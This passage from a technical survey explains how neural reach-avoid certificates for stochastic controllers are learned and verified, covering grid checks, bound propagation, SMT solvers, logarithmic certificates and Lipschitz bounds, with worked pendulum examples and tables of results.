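| Task | 100 PPO iterations, both networks trained | 20 PPO iterations, policy fixed | 20 PPO iterations, both networks trained |
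|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | failed (10 rounds) | 96.7% (4 rounds) |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | failed (7 rounds) | failed (7 rounds) |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed (9 rounds) | 80.9% (3 rounds) |

Certification failed on all three tasks when the policy was fixed, but succeeded on two of them within four rounds when the learner could change the policy. So guidance from the certificate conditions improved these policies, or at least made them easier to certify. The experiment doesn't show which, because a timeout could mean either that the fixed policy was unsafe or that the learner merely failed to find a certificate for it.

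The pendulum failed either way, although the loop had certified 92.1% after full pre-training. Žikelić and colleagues conclude that the algorithm needs a decent policy to start from. On the linear system, however, the undertrained policy ended with a higher bound (96.7%) than the fully trained one (93.3%). Differences of a few percentage points between such runs are probably weak evidence about the quality of the policies.

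They also conclude that reinforcement learning with a suitable reward isn't enough, and that the policy needs correction before it can have a guarantee. The table supports this for policies trained for 20 iterations, but it doesn't show what would happen with a well-trained policy that stays fixed. Keeping the policy fixed has worked in some cases. Lechner and colleagues did so and proved stability for both of their test systems, a linear one after four rounds and a pendulum after two, but they had trained the policies with the Lipschitz penalty to make verification easier. Kong and colleagues certified a reach-avoid probability of 95% for a pendulum controller that other researchers had trained.

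### Verifying a policy or finding one that can be verified

Chatterjee and colleagues list three uses of the loop: learning a policy with a guarantee, verifying an existing policy, and repairing one that falls short. The program changes little between these uses; to verify a fixed policy, the learner leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

A company that has tested a controller for months wants a proof about that controller. Repair produces a proof about a network with different weights, and the old test results don't automatically carry over to it. The new policy may also be worse in ways that the specification doesn't mention. The loss contains no reward, so training may make the policy slower or less energy-efficient if this makes the certificate easier to find. Lechner and colleagues sketch joint training as an extension of their method, but say that it ensures only stability and doesn't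 optimise the expected reward. They leave combining the two to future work.

A method described as verification may still change the policy. Badings and colleagues define their problem as checking whether a given policy satisfies a specification, but their learner also updates that policy in response to counterexamples. The certificate therefore applies to the final policy, which often differs from the original.

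If the policy isn't fixed in advance, joint training is the more natural choice. Kong and colleagues argue that existing controllers, especially deep neural ones, often don't achieve high reach-avoid probabilities. Engineers then retrain them without knowing what to improve. Kong and colleagues' method trains the controller and certificate on the same loss. It reached the required 95% on all four systems they tried, including a pendulum swinging up from near the bottom and a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft passing from near-hover to forward flight. The pendulum took about five minutes and the aircraft almost 23 hours. Every simulated run succeeded, so here too the certified 95% was probably well below the true probability.

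### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, train a second network alongside the policy to estimate the value function. This function gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. The loop described above makes no further use of this network. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that under suitable rewards the value function already contains a certificate.

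The simplest case is a policy that reaches a target with probability 1 and stays there. Let the reward be 1 for each step in the target and 0 elsewhere, and call the value function U. No state can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ). The certificate is the shortfall from this maximum:

W(x) = 1/(1−γ) − U(x)

W is never negative. Outside the target there is no immediate reward, so U(x) is γ times the expected value of U after one step. That expected value is therefore U(x)/γ, so U rises on average by U(x)·(1−γ)/γ and W falls by the same amount. U rises because future rewards are one step closer and are discounted less.

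For W to be a ranking supermartingale, it must fall by at least some fixed ε per step everywhere outside the target. This holds if the average time to reach the target is at most some number H from every state, because U is then at least γ^H/(1−γ) and W falls by at least γ^(H−1) per step.

We can check this on the version of the walk in which position 4 is harmless and always leads back to 3. With γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10, and W is 0, 1.69, 3.07, 4.14 and 4.72 at positions 0 to 4. From position 1, the expected next value of W is 0.25·3.07 = 0.77, a fall of 0.92. The smallest fall is 0.59, at position 4. So evaluating the policy produced a valid ranking supermartingale without a separate search.

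The theorem applies to all properties in linear temporal logic, including reaching a target and visiting two regions infinitely often while avoiding a third. An automaton translates the property into pairs of sets (A, B), where a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. For each pair, the certificate must fall by ε on average in A outside B, must not rise outside both sets, and can change in any way in B.

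Abate and colleagues give two reward designs for this. The first gives a reward of 1 in B and in states from which the system never visits A or B again. Identifying such states requires knowing how the policy behaves in the long run, which is usually unrealistic. The second needs only the specification. It rewards B, penalises A outside B, and discounts only at steps where the reward isn't zero. This unusual discounting makes the value function harder to learn by standard methods, and how well it works with sampled data is an open question.

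The theorem's main restriction is that the policy must satisfy the property with probability 1. It therefore doesn't cover the original walk, which ends at the unsafe position in 2.5% of runs. At position 4 the walk's future rewards are zero, so W is at its maximum there and never falls.

For this small walk, though, the same function gives a reach-avoid bound. If we divide W by its value at the start, it meets all four RASM conditions. This proves a threshold equal to the average of γ^t over all runs, where t is the time at which a run reaches the target and failed runs count as 0. The threshold is 82.2% for γ = 0.9, 95.8% for γ = 0.99 and 97.3% for γ = 0.999, approaching the true 97.5%. This calculation covers only five states and does not prove a general theorem. In a continuous system, the value function may come arbitrarily close to zero in safe states, and then there is no fixed ε.

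Abate and colleagues tested their theorem on a maze of 20 by 20 cells with a slippery floor, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, they chose one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and then checked the certificate conditions at every reachable state. The certificates were valid for all the satisfying policies and failed for all the others. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, independently computed a probability of 1 for every satisfying policy and between 2% and 83% for the rest.

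The test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the method is useful in practice, because PRISM can compute the probability in a finite maze directly, without a certificate. The method would be useful in continuous systems, where a neural network has to approximate the value function, but Abate and colleagues leave this for future work. The approximation would have to be quite accurate. Suppose a policy needs up to 100 steps on average and γ is 0.99. W can then be as high as 63, but its guaranteed fall per step is only 0.99^99, or about 0.37. An error of more than half that amount, or about 0.3% of W's range, could make W appear to rise where it should fall.

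A verifier would still have to check the result at every state. If it accepts, the guarantee holds even if nobody has confirmed the theorem's assumptions about the policy. If it rejects, either the approximation is too inaccurate or the policy doesn't satisfy the property with probability 1, and we can't tell which from the rejection alone.

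## Checking the certificate at every state: grids, interval bounds and SMT solvers

Of the three RASM conditions that the verifier has to check, the initial and safety conditions involve only V. To check them, the verifier needs an upper bound on V over the initial set and a lower bound on V over the unsafe set. Standard methods for bounding a neural network's output over a region can compute both.

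The expected decrease condition is much harder to check, because it must hold at infinitely many states and contains an integral over the noise that involves both the policy and the certificate network. For a system without noise, a program can pass the condition to a solver as a single formula. Noise adds the integral, so the solver would also need a formula for its value, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether one exists in general.

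Žikelić and colleagues therefore replace the exact average with an upper bound, and the infinitely many states with a finite grid.

### One stricter inequality per grid point

Every state lies within a distance τ, called the mesh, of some grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. If the expected next value of V is far enough below V at a grid point, it is also below V at every state within τ of that point, because neither quantity can change much over that distance.

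We can work out how much is enough for the pendulum, whose equations have a Lipschitz constant of 8.4. Suppose the certificate has a Lipschitz constant of 30 and the policy has one of 1, and consider a state 0.001 from a grid point.

- The policy's actions at the two points differ by at most 0.001, so state and action together differ by at most 0.002.
- For the same noise, the next states differ by at most 8.4·0.002 = 0.0168.
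- The values of V at the next states differ by at most 30·0.0168 = 0.504. This is true for every noise value, so it is also true for the average.
- The values of V at the two points themselves differ by at most 30·0.001 = 0.03.

In the worst case, the expected next value of V is 0.504 higher at the nearby state than at the grid point, and the current value is 0.03 lower. So if V falls on average by more than 0.534 at the grid point, it also falls on average at the nearby state.

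With general constants, the same steps give τ·L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) for the next value and τ·L_V for the current one. Their sum is τ·K, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1), the margin that also appears in the learner's loss. The verifier checks at each relevant grid point x̃ that

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w))] < V(x̃) − τ·K.

The inequality holds with a positive margin at each grid point. Since there are finitely many points, the smallest margin is also positive, and V falls by at least that much at every state in between. This smallest margin is the ε in the definition of a RASM.

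The decrease condition exempts the target and the states where V is above 1/(1−p). The verifier can skip a grid point only if all the cells around it are exempt, because a state just outside the target may have its nearest grid point inside. So V must also decrease at some points just inside the target, although the definition of a RASM doesn't require this.

### How many points the grid needs

For the pendulum at a threshold of 90%, the Lipschitz constant of V must be at least 30, because V has to rise from at most 1 at an angle of 0.3, where the initial set ends, to at least 10 at an angle of 0.6, where the unsafe set begins. With a constant of 30 and L_π = 1, K is 534. If the expected decrease in V is 0.5 at every state where the certificate requires a decrease, the mesh has to be below 0.5/534, or about 0.00094.

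The state furthest from the grid points is the centre of a cell. Its distance from the corners is one cell side in two dimensions, 1.5 sides in three and 2 sides in four, so the cells also have to shrink as the number of state variables grows. The table shows the grid size if every variable has the pendulum's range of 1.4 and the constants stay the same.

| State variables | Points per axis | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
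|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 2.2 million | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 2,200 | 11 billion | 3 hours |
| 4 | 3,000 | 80 trillion | 2.5 years |

A uniform grid is wasteful, because V may fall by much more than 0.5 in most of the state space. Where it falls by 5, the cells can be ten times as wide. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a verifier that starts with a coarse grid and splits only the cells that fail the check. If a cell fails even with the margin set to zero, the verifier stops and returns the cell's centre as a counterexample. The 2022 experiments used this refinement but split each cell at most once.

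The margin is also conservative. It is calculated as if the policy, the system and the certificate were all at their steepest, and in the worst direction, at every state. Badings and colleagues later derived smaller constants, which allow a coarser mesh.

### Bounding a network over a box

The verifier still needs guaranteed bounds on V over whole regions. Interval bound propagation supplies them by replacing each number in the network's computation with an interval that contains all its possible values.

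Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. Its hidden layer has two ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into 0:

h₁ = max(x − y, 0)

h₂ = max(x + y − 1, 0)

The output is h₁ + h₂. The largest value of x − y is 1 − 0 = 1 and the smallest is 0 − 1 = −1. In general, the upper bound uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. The ReLU maps the interval [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The other unit has the same bounds, so the output lies between 0 and 2.

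The true maximum is 1. The unit h₁ reaches 1 only if y is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only if y is 1, but the intervals no longer show that both units share the same y. The bound is therefore valid but too high. Splitting the inputs into 4 equal boxes lowers the largest upper bound to 1.5, and splitting them into 16 lowers it to 1.25.

The verifier can check the initial and safety conditions using only the bounds on V over each cell. The upper bound must be at most 1 in every cell that touches the initial set, and the lower bound must be at least 1/(1−p) in every cell that touches the unsafe set. The decrease check can skip any cell whose lower bound exceeds 1/(1−p).

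### Averaging over the noise

At a grid point the state and the action are fixed, and only the noise varies. The verifier divides the range of the noise into cells. For each cell it computes a box that contains all possible next states, and uses interval bound propagation to find an upper bound on V in that box. It then multiplies each bound by the probability of its noise cell and adds up the results. The sum can't be lower than the true average of V over the next states, because each bound is at least as high as V at every next state its cell can produce.

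In the pendulum, each of the two noise terms lies between −1 and 1. If we cut this range at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the four pieces have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Two independent noise terms give 16 cells, with probabilities from 1/64 in the corners to 9/64 in the middle.

This bound can be considerably too high. Suppose V rises with slope 30 in both the angle and the velocity around the next state. The noise then changes V by 0.3·w₁ + 0.63·w₂, which is zero on average. But the bound uses the upper end of each piece, 0.25 above its middle, so it exceeds the true average by 0.25·(0.3 + 0.63), or about 0.23.

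If V really falls by 0.5, the verifier can prove a fall of only 0.27, and the margin τ·K must fit within that 0.27. The grid therefore grows from 2.2 million to 7.8 million points. Each point requires passing 16 boxes through the network, for a total of about 125 million. With 256 noise cells, the excess drops to 0.06 and the grid to 2.9 million points, but the total rises to more than 700 million boxes, so finer noise cells don't always reduce the total work.

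The method works if the noise is bounded or its components are independent of each other. Bounded noise can be divided into finitely many cells of finite size. For unbounded noise, such as a Gaussian, the verifier describes each component by its quantile, the probability that the component is smaller than its current value. Quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so four equal cells have probability 1/4 each. For a Gaussian, the boundaries between these cells are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 standard deviations. The outermost cells contain arbitrarily large noise values, so V has a finite bound there only because the state space is bounded. If the components are independent, the probability of a cell that combines several components is the product of their separate probabilities.

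In their main text, Žikelić and colleagues weight each cell by its probability, as described here, but the formula in their appendix, which Chatterjee and colleagues repeat, uses the volume of the largest cell. The two weightings agree after the change to quantiles if all cells are equal. For other noise they can differ, and if the noise is concentrated in a region of volume less than 1, weighting by volume can give a result below the true average, which would make the check unsound.

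### Searching for a violation with a solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values of the variables make a logical formula with arithmetic true. If the formula describes a violation of the certificate conditions and the solver proves that no values satisfy it, the certificate is valid at every state. This method needs no grid or Lipschitz constants.

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, use this method to prove upper bounds on the probability that a program with random choices ever reaches a set A of bad states. They first presented it in 2023. Their certificate is a stochastic barrier function on a different scale. It is at least 1 on A, doesn't rise on average anywhere else, and is below some number q on the initial states. The probability of reaching A is then at most q. The solver, Z3, looks for a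 state s for which at least one of these statements is true:

- s is in A, and V(s) < 1
- s is outside A, and the expected next value of V is greater than V(s)
- s is an initial state, and V(s) ≥ q

If Z3 finds such a state, the learner adds it to its training data. A binary search finds the smallest q that works.

The formula has to contain the expected next value as an explicit expression. This is easy if the noise consists of coin tosses. In one of the test programs, a robot moves back by 2 or forward by 1 with equal probability. The expected next value at x is ½·V(x − 2) + ½·V(x + 1), which evaluates the network twice and needs no integral. For more complicated programs, Abate and colleagues use a tool that derives the expression from the source code. They train V with softplus units, which are smooth, but replace them with ReLUs before the check so that Z3 can handle the formula.

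They tested the method on 17 small programs, which model either robots or computations on unreliable hardware, and compared it with an established method that finds linear certificates by linear programming. On four programs no linear certificate exists, and the neural certificates gave bounds between 4% and 12%. On six others the neural bounds were clearly better. For a robot walking beside a cliff, the bound on the probability of falling dropped from 45% to about 6%. On the seven simplest programs the neural bounds were slightly worse. The linear method took less than half a second per program, and the neural method took between 6 seconds and about 4 minutes.

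A neural certificate can give a tighter bound than a linear one and still be far from the true probability. The robot that starts at position 10 is safe once it gets below 0 and fails if it gets above 100. The best neural bound on its failure probability is 2.7%, compared with 9.9% for the linear method. But the function 1.618^x, where 1.618 is the golden ratio, stays constant on average as the robot moves, so by Ville's inequality the failure probability is at most 1.618^10/1.618^101, which is less than 1 in 10^18. The neural certificate had only three ReLU units, so it had too few straight pieces to follow an exponential curve.

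The certificates in these tests had at most two layers, with one to four units per layer, and none of the programs contained a neural policy. Each ReLU can be on or off, and the solver has to account for the possible combinations. Four units have at most 16, but the two layers of 128 units in Žikelić and colleagues' certificates have up to 2^256, or about 10^77. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the computation required still tends to grow very quickly with the size of the network. Abate says there is an acute need for more scalable methods. He mentions one proposal that drops the solver and reuses the training samples, but it gives only a statistical guarantee.

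### Linear bounds and splitting

Linear bound propagation is a compromise between intervals, which are fast but loose, and solvers, which are exact but slow. It encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its inputs by replacing each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. If the input of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u).

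In the tiny network above, the inputs of both units range from −1 to 1, so the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x + y)/2. Adding them gives an output of at most x + ½, because y cancels. The upper bound is 1.5, compared with 2 from interval bounds.

| Number of boxes | Interval bound | Linear bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1 |

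To prove that the output is at most 1.3, interval bounds need boxes with a quarter of the original side length, while linear bounds need only half. The usual way to choose the boxes is branch and bound, which computes bounds for a large box, accepts the box if the bounds prove the condition, and otherwise splits it and repeats the check on each part.

Linear bounds also make it easy to average over the noise, because the average of a linear function is its value at the average noise. If V is linear around the next state, as in the pendulum example, a linear bound adds no slack, while the 16 noise cells added 0.23.

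Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, applied bound propagation with branch and bound to stochastic barrier functions. They expected it to be less pessimistic than a grid with Lipschitz constants, because earlier comparisons on ordinary neural networks had suggested this.

The clearest evidence on speed comes from systems without noise. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check barrier functions for deterministic continuous-time systems. Their condition involves the slope of the certificate instead of an expected value, so they extend the linear bounds to slopes. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. For each region, they try to prove that the condition holds, then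 that it fails, and split the region along its longest edge if neither proof succeeds. A graphics processor handles many regions at once.

Vertovec and colleagues compared their program with dReal, an SMT solver that also accepts functions such as sine and tanh. On two test systems whose certificates have two layers of 64 units, their program took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two further systems. Their program took 25 seconds on one of these and 145 on the other, whose certificate has layers of 128, 256 and 128 units.

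Large networks are therefore less of an obstacle for this method, but the number of regions can still grow very large. Of the two test systems with a control input, the one with two state variables took 6 seconds and about 4,600 regions. The other, a pole balanced on a cart, has four state variables and took 36 minutes and 3 million regions. The two certificates are of similar size, so the difference must come mainly from the systems.

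### What each method can handle

All three methods are sound in principle, because they accept a certificate only after proving that its conditions hold everywhere. They differ in which systems and networks they can handle and in how much one can learn from a failed check.

| Method | Functions it accepts | Noise | Meaning of a failed check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a Lipschitz margin | Any with known Lipschitz constants | Bounded, or with independent components | V may still be valid | Number of state variables |
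| SMT solver (Z3) | Those that the solver's arithmetic can express, including ones with jumps | The average needs an explicit formula | A real violation | Network size |
| Linear bounds with splitting | Any with computable linear bounds, such as ReLU and tanh networks | Needs bounds on the average | A real violation, or too coarse a division | Number of regions |

These methods accept different functions. The pendulum's sine term has a Lipschitz constant and good linear bounds on small intervals, but Z3 works with polynomial arithmetic and can't treat it exactly. Z3 can handle a program that jumps to a different state when a counter reaches 10, although the program has no Lipschitz constant at the jump. Z3 can also prove a condition on an unbounded state space, which no finite grid covers.

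For the grid method, a larger network mainly makes each evaluation slower, but it can also increase the computed Lipschitz constants, which requires a finer grid. An extra state variable adds far more computation, as in the earlier increase from 2.2 million to 11 billion points. Any V that meets the conditions with some margin will pass once the mesh and the noise cells are small enough, though this may require more points than any computer can check.

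Rounding can undermine these guarantees. The proof by Žikelić and colleagues treats every quantity as an exact real number, but neural networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The margin τ·K doesn't cover this error, because it accounts only for the states between grid points. If the inequality appears to hold by only a billionth, rounding could be the reason. A program can avoid the problem by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Abate and colleagues instead use certificates with rational weights, which Z3 can treat exactly.

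## Why high probabilities are hard to certify, and the logarithmic remedy

A grid check for the pendulum is feasible at a threshold of 90%, but not at 99.9999%. Between these thresholds the level 1/(1−p) rises from 10 to a million. The certificate V has to climb from at most 1 on the initial states to at least this level on the unsafe states. If d is the smallest distance between an initial and an unsafe state, the Lipschitz constant of V therefore satisfies

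L_V ≥ (1/(1−p) − 1)/d.

At a distance of 1 and a threshold of 99.9999%, L_V is at least 999,999. In the pendulum the distance is 0.3, so L_V is at least 3.3 million. Better training can't lower this bound, because it follows from the definition of a RASM.

The steepness is a problem mainly where V is small. V is never negative, and it is at most 1 in the part of the initial set outside the target. From there, its expected value can fall by at most 1 in a step, so the margin τ·K can't exceed 1. With the constants used earlier for the pendulum (8.4 for the system and 1 for the policy), K is at least 59 million, so the mesh τ has to be below 0.000000017. Covering just this part of the initial set requires about 700 trillion grid points, which would take 22 years to check at a million points per second.

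The problem hardly arises at modest thresholds. For example, *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses an ordinary certificate with a level of 20 to prove a probability of 95.1%.

### Taking the logarithm

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM instead of the RASM itself. A continuous function V is a logarithmic RASM (logRASM) if it meets three conditions, where ln is the natural logarithm:

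1. **Initial condition:** V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. **Safety condition:** V(x) ≥ ln(1/(1−p)) at every unsafe state.
3. **Expected decrease condition:** there is a single number ε > 0 such that ln E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), w)))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state x outside the target where V(x) < ln(1/(1−p)).

V may be negative here. It only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/(1−p)), which is 13.8 for a threshold of 99.9999%. At a distance of 1, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant drops from about a million to 13.8. The table shows the same comparison for the pendulum.

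| Threshold p | Level for a RASM | Smallest possible L_V | Level for a logRASM | Smallest possible L_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 330 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 33,330 | 9.2 | 31 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 13.8 | 46 |

To show that a logRASM proves the threshold, Badings and colleagues show that exp(V) is a RASM. It is always positive, it is at most exp(0) = 1 on the initial states, and it is at least 1/(1−p) on the unsafe ones. Applying the exponential to both sides of the third condition gives

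E[exp(V(f(x, π(x), w)))] ≤ exp(−ε)·exp(V(x)).

So exp(V) falls by at least a fixed fraction in expectation. A RASM has to fall by at least a fixed amount, which a fixed fraction guarantees only if exp(V) can't get arbitrarily close to zero. It can't, because V is continuous on a closed, bounded state space and so has a minimum m. The expected fall is therefore at least exp(m)·(1 − exp(−ε)), which is positive.

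Taking the logarithm of the five-state walk's RASM, 2^(x−1), gives a linear logRASM, (x − 1)·ln 2. The RASM's expected next value is 0.875 times its present value, so the logRASM meets the third condition with ε = 0.13 everywhere.

Switching from RASMs to logRASMs barely affects which thresholds are provable in principle. The logarithm of any RASM that is positive everywhere is a logRASM. A RASM that is zero somewhere has no logarithm there, but we can add a small constant to it and rescale, which lowers the threshold by as little as we like. The logarithm does change what the network has to represent and how the verifier checks it.

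### What the stricter decrease condition costs

For the same function V, the logarithmic decrease condition is stricter than the ordinary one. By Jensen's inequality, ln E[exp(V)] is at least E[V], because the exponential gives more weight to outcomes where V is high. (Badings and colleagues write at this point that the new condition is "easier to satisfy", but the inequality makes it harder.)

The walk shows why the stricter condition is necessary. The function V(x) = 2(x − 1) falls by 1 on average at every position between the ends. If this average decrease were enough, the function's value of 6 at the unsafe position would prove a success probability of at least 1 − exp(−6), or 99.75%, but the true probability is 97.5%. The logarithmic condition excludes this function because exp(V) nearly doubles on average at each step.

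When the noise is small, a logRASM requires little extra decrease in V, roughly half the variance of V after one step. Suppose a logRASM for the pendulum has a slope of 46 in both the angle and the velocity around the next state. The random kicks then make ln E[exp(V)] about 0.1 higher than E[V]. Moving the rod 0.05 closer to upright lowers V by 2.3, so a policy that makes steady progress can easily offset this difference. In return, V has to rise by only 13.8 instead of a million. The extra decrease grows with the square of both the noise and the slope, so it could be considerable for a system with strong noise or a much steeper certificate.

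### A margin that grows with the certificate

Applying the ordinary grid check to exp(V) would bring back the old problem. Below the level, the slope of the exponential function can be as high as 1/(1−p), so the verifier would have to use the Lipschitz constant K′ = K/(1−p), where K is the constant for V after one step. The margin would then be τ·K′ at every grid point, although exp(V) is that steep only near the level.

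Badings and colleagues instead work out the margin on the logarithmic scale:

- At a state within τ of a grid point x̃, the next value of V is at most τ·K higher than at x̃ for the same noise.
- The next value of exp(V) is therefore at most exp(τ·K) times as high. This holds for every noise value, so it also holds for the average.
- Suppose that ln E[exp(V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w)))] is less than V_LB − τ·K, where V_LB is a lower bound on V over the cell around x̃.
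- The average of exp(V) one step after any state in the cell is then below exp(τ·K)·exp(V_LB − τ·K) = exp(V_LB), which is no higher than its present value.

The factor exp(τ·K) cancels, so the margin is a percentage of the current value rather than a fixed amount. The logarithmic check succeeds whenever the ordinary check on exp(V) does.

The paper's numerical example uses a threshold of 99.99% and a V_LB of 5. The paper gives 20 as the value of K′, but the printed results follow if 20 is instead the value of K and the mesh is 0.001. K′ is then 200,000, and the ordinary margin is 200. The ordinary check requires the expected next value of exp(V) to be below exp(5) − 200 = −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. The logarithmic check requires it to be below exp(5 − 0.02) = 145.5, which is only about 2% less than exp(5).

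The ordinary check would need a mesh of about 0.000015 to give a limit of 145.5. The logarithmic check therefore works with a grid 68 times coarser in each dimension, or about 4,600 times fewer points in two dimensions.

For a fine mesh, this advantage is roughly a factor of the level divided by exp(V). With a level of 10,000, the factor is about 10,000 per dimension where V is 0, and it falls to about 1, or almost no advantage, as exp(V) approaches the level. The advantage is therefore largest around the initial states, where the ordinary check needs its finest grid.

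### Tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is intractable in general, so the verifier uses an upper bound. A loose bound makes the grid finer than necessary. The usual bound is the product of each weight matrix's largest column sum.

Badings and colleagues illustrate their improvement with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden ReLU units:

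h₁ = max(4x − y, 0)

h₂ = max(−x + y, 0)

The output is h₁ + 2h₂. Changing x by 1 can change the hidden units by 4 + 1 = 5 in total, and changing a hidden unit by 1 can change the output by up to 2. The usual bound is therefore 5·2 = 10.

This is too high because it treats the whole change of 5 as if it went through h₂, when 4 of the 5 goes through h₁, which affects the output only half as much. Weighted norms account for this by counting a change in h₁ at half its size. The first layer's bound drops from 5 to 4·½ + 1 = 3, and the product drops to 3·2 = 6. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, weighting each unit in proportion to how much it can affect the output. Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a lower product. The result equals the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the product of the network's absolute weights along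 each path. For x this is 4·1 + 1·2 = 6.

The second improvement uses the signs of the weights. A ReLU can be written as ½z + ½|z|, the average of a linear function and an absolute value. If both hidden units were linear, the two effects of x would partly cancel, and the output would be (4x − y) + 2(−x + y) = 2x + y. The Lipschitz constant of this linear part is 2. The absolute values prevent this cancellation, so the bound of 6 applies to the other part. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, which is the network's true constant because the output is 4x − y where only h₁ is active. Averaging without the weights would give (2 + 10)/2 = 6.

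The averaging works for any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including softplus and tanh. Each hidden layer doubles the number of terms, but the networks in the experiments have at most three hidden layers, so they need at most eight terms.

Badings and colleagues compared their bounds with those of LipBaB, a program that keeps improving its bound for as long as it runs. Their method takes 0.2 milliseconds once the code is compiled. LipBaB takes half a second to produce its first bound, which is 40% higher on average. It usually needs more than 100 seconds to produce a better bound than theirs. Since the verifier takes around 20 seconds per round, waiting for a better bound would probably not be worthwhile.

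Their bound on the Lipschitz constant can still be tightened. For the pendulum certificate at 99.9999%, it averages 120. LipBaB lowers this to 81 and gives a lower bound of 67 on the true constant. No logRASM for this specification can have a Lipschitz constant below 46.

Treating the state and the action separately also reduces K. The pendulum's constant is 1.7875 for the state and 8.4 for the action. The trained policy has a constant of about 0.47, so the combined factor is 1.7875 + 8.4·0.47 ≈ 5.7. The older formula, which uses 8.4 for both, gives 12.3. With a certificate constant of 120, K is about 690, so a fall of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale is enough on a grid with mesh 0.001, which has about 2 million points.

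### Refining the grid where it helps

Most of the state space doesn't need a mesh of 0.001. The verifier therefore starts with a mesh of 0.01 in two dimensions and splits only the cells that fail, as the verifier of Chatterjee and colleagues does.

Badings and colleagues also adapt the size of the new cells to how badly the check failed. With K at 690 and a mesh of 0.01, V must fall by about 6.9. If it falls by only 3 at some point, the suggested mesh is 0.8·3/690, or about 0.0035, where the factor of 0.8 allows for a smaller fall at neighbouring points. Dividing each side of the cell by three achieves this mesh with 9 new cells, whereas always dividing by ten would create 100. Cells that have already passed need no further checks.

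The learner's loss has its own mesh size, which sets the target decrease in V. A coarser mesh makes V harder to train but quicker to verify. Badings and colleagues start with a coarse mesh and reduce its size by 20% after each round to make training easier.

The new loss omits two terms from the earlier one. The first penalized Lipschitz constants, which made little difference once the logarithm had reduced those constants. The second pushed the minimum of V into the target set, which made the results worse at high thresholds.

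### Results in two dimensions

Badings and colleagues presented the method at the Computer Aided Verification conference in July 2025. They tested it on the three tasks from 2022 and on a harder layout of the linear system, in which obstacles stand between the initial states and the target. The networks have three hidden layers of 128 units. For each threshold they ran the program with ten random seeds, each giving different initial weights and training data. They counted a threshold as failed if three or more of the ten runs did not finish within 30 minutes.

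To separate the effects of the two main ideas, they also ran versions with only logRASMs, only the tighter Lipschitz bounds, and neither. The version with neither is the baseline, which checks nearly the same conditions as Žikelić and colleagues did. The table gives the highest threshold each version certified and the average time it took.

| Task | Both improvements | Only logRASMs | Only tighter bounds | Baseline |
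|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9999% (42 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9% (699 s) |
| Linear system, hard layout | 99.9999% (175 s) | 99% (668 s) | none | none |
| Pendulum | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 90% (191 s) | 80% (721 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99% (391 s) | 80% (252 s) |

The full method certified a reach-avoid probability of 99.9999% on all four tasks. On the pendulum, the baseline took 721 seconds to certify 80% and failed at every higher threshold. The logarithm accounts for most of the gain in the threshold on three of the tasks, but the hard layout needs both of the method's improvements.

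The baseline may be somewhat weaker than the original program. Žikelić and colleagues certified 92.1% on their pendulum and 90.4% on collision avoidance, but they allowed three hours instead of 30 minutes. The loss that Badings and colleagues give for the baseline also lacks the Lipschitz penalty, which matters more for an ordinary RASM. But the penalty can't lower L_V below the minimum that the definition imposes, so it could not have made 99.9999% feasible.

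With both improvements, raising the threshold adds little time. The pendulum takes 77 seconds at 80% and 137 seconds at 99.9999%, and the linear system takes about the same time at both. This is probably partly because failures are avoidable in these tasks. The pendulum's noise is bounded and its motor is strong, so a policy can swing the rod inwards at a velocity of 0.6, stop it within 0.15 of upright, and reach the target every time. If the trained policy is equally reliable, it meets both thresholds, and the only difficulty is proving it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about systems that really fail once in a million runs.

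### Three and four dimensions

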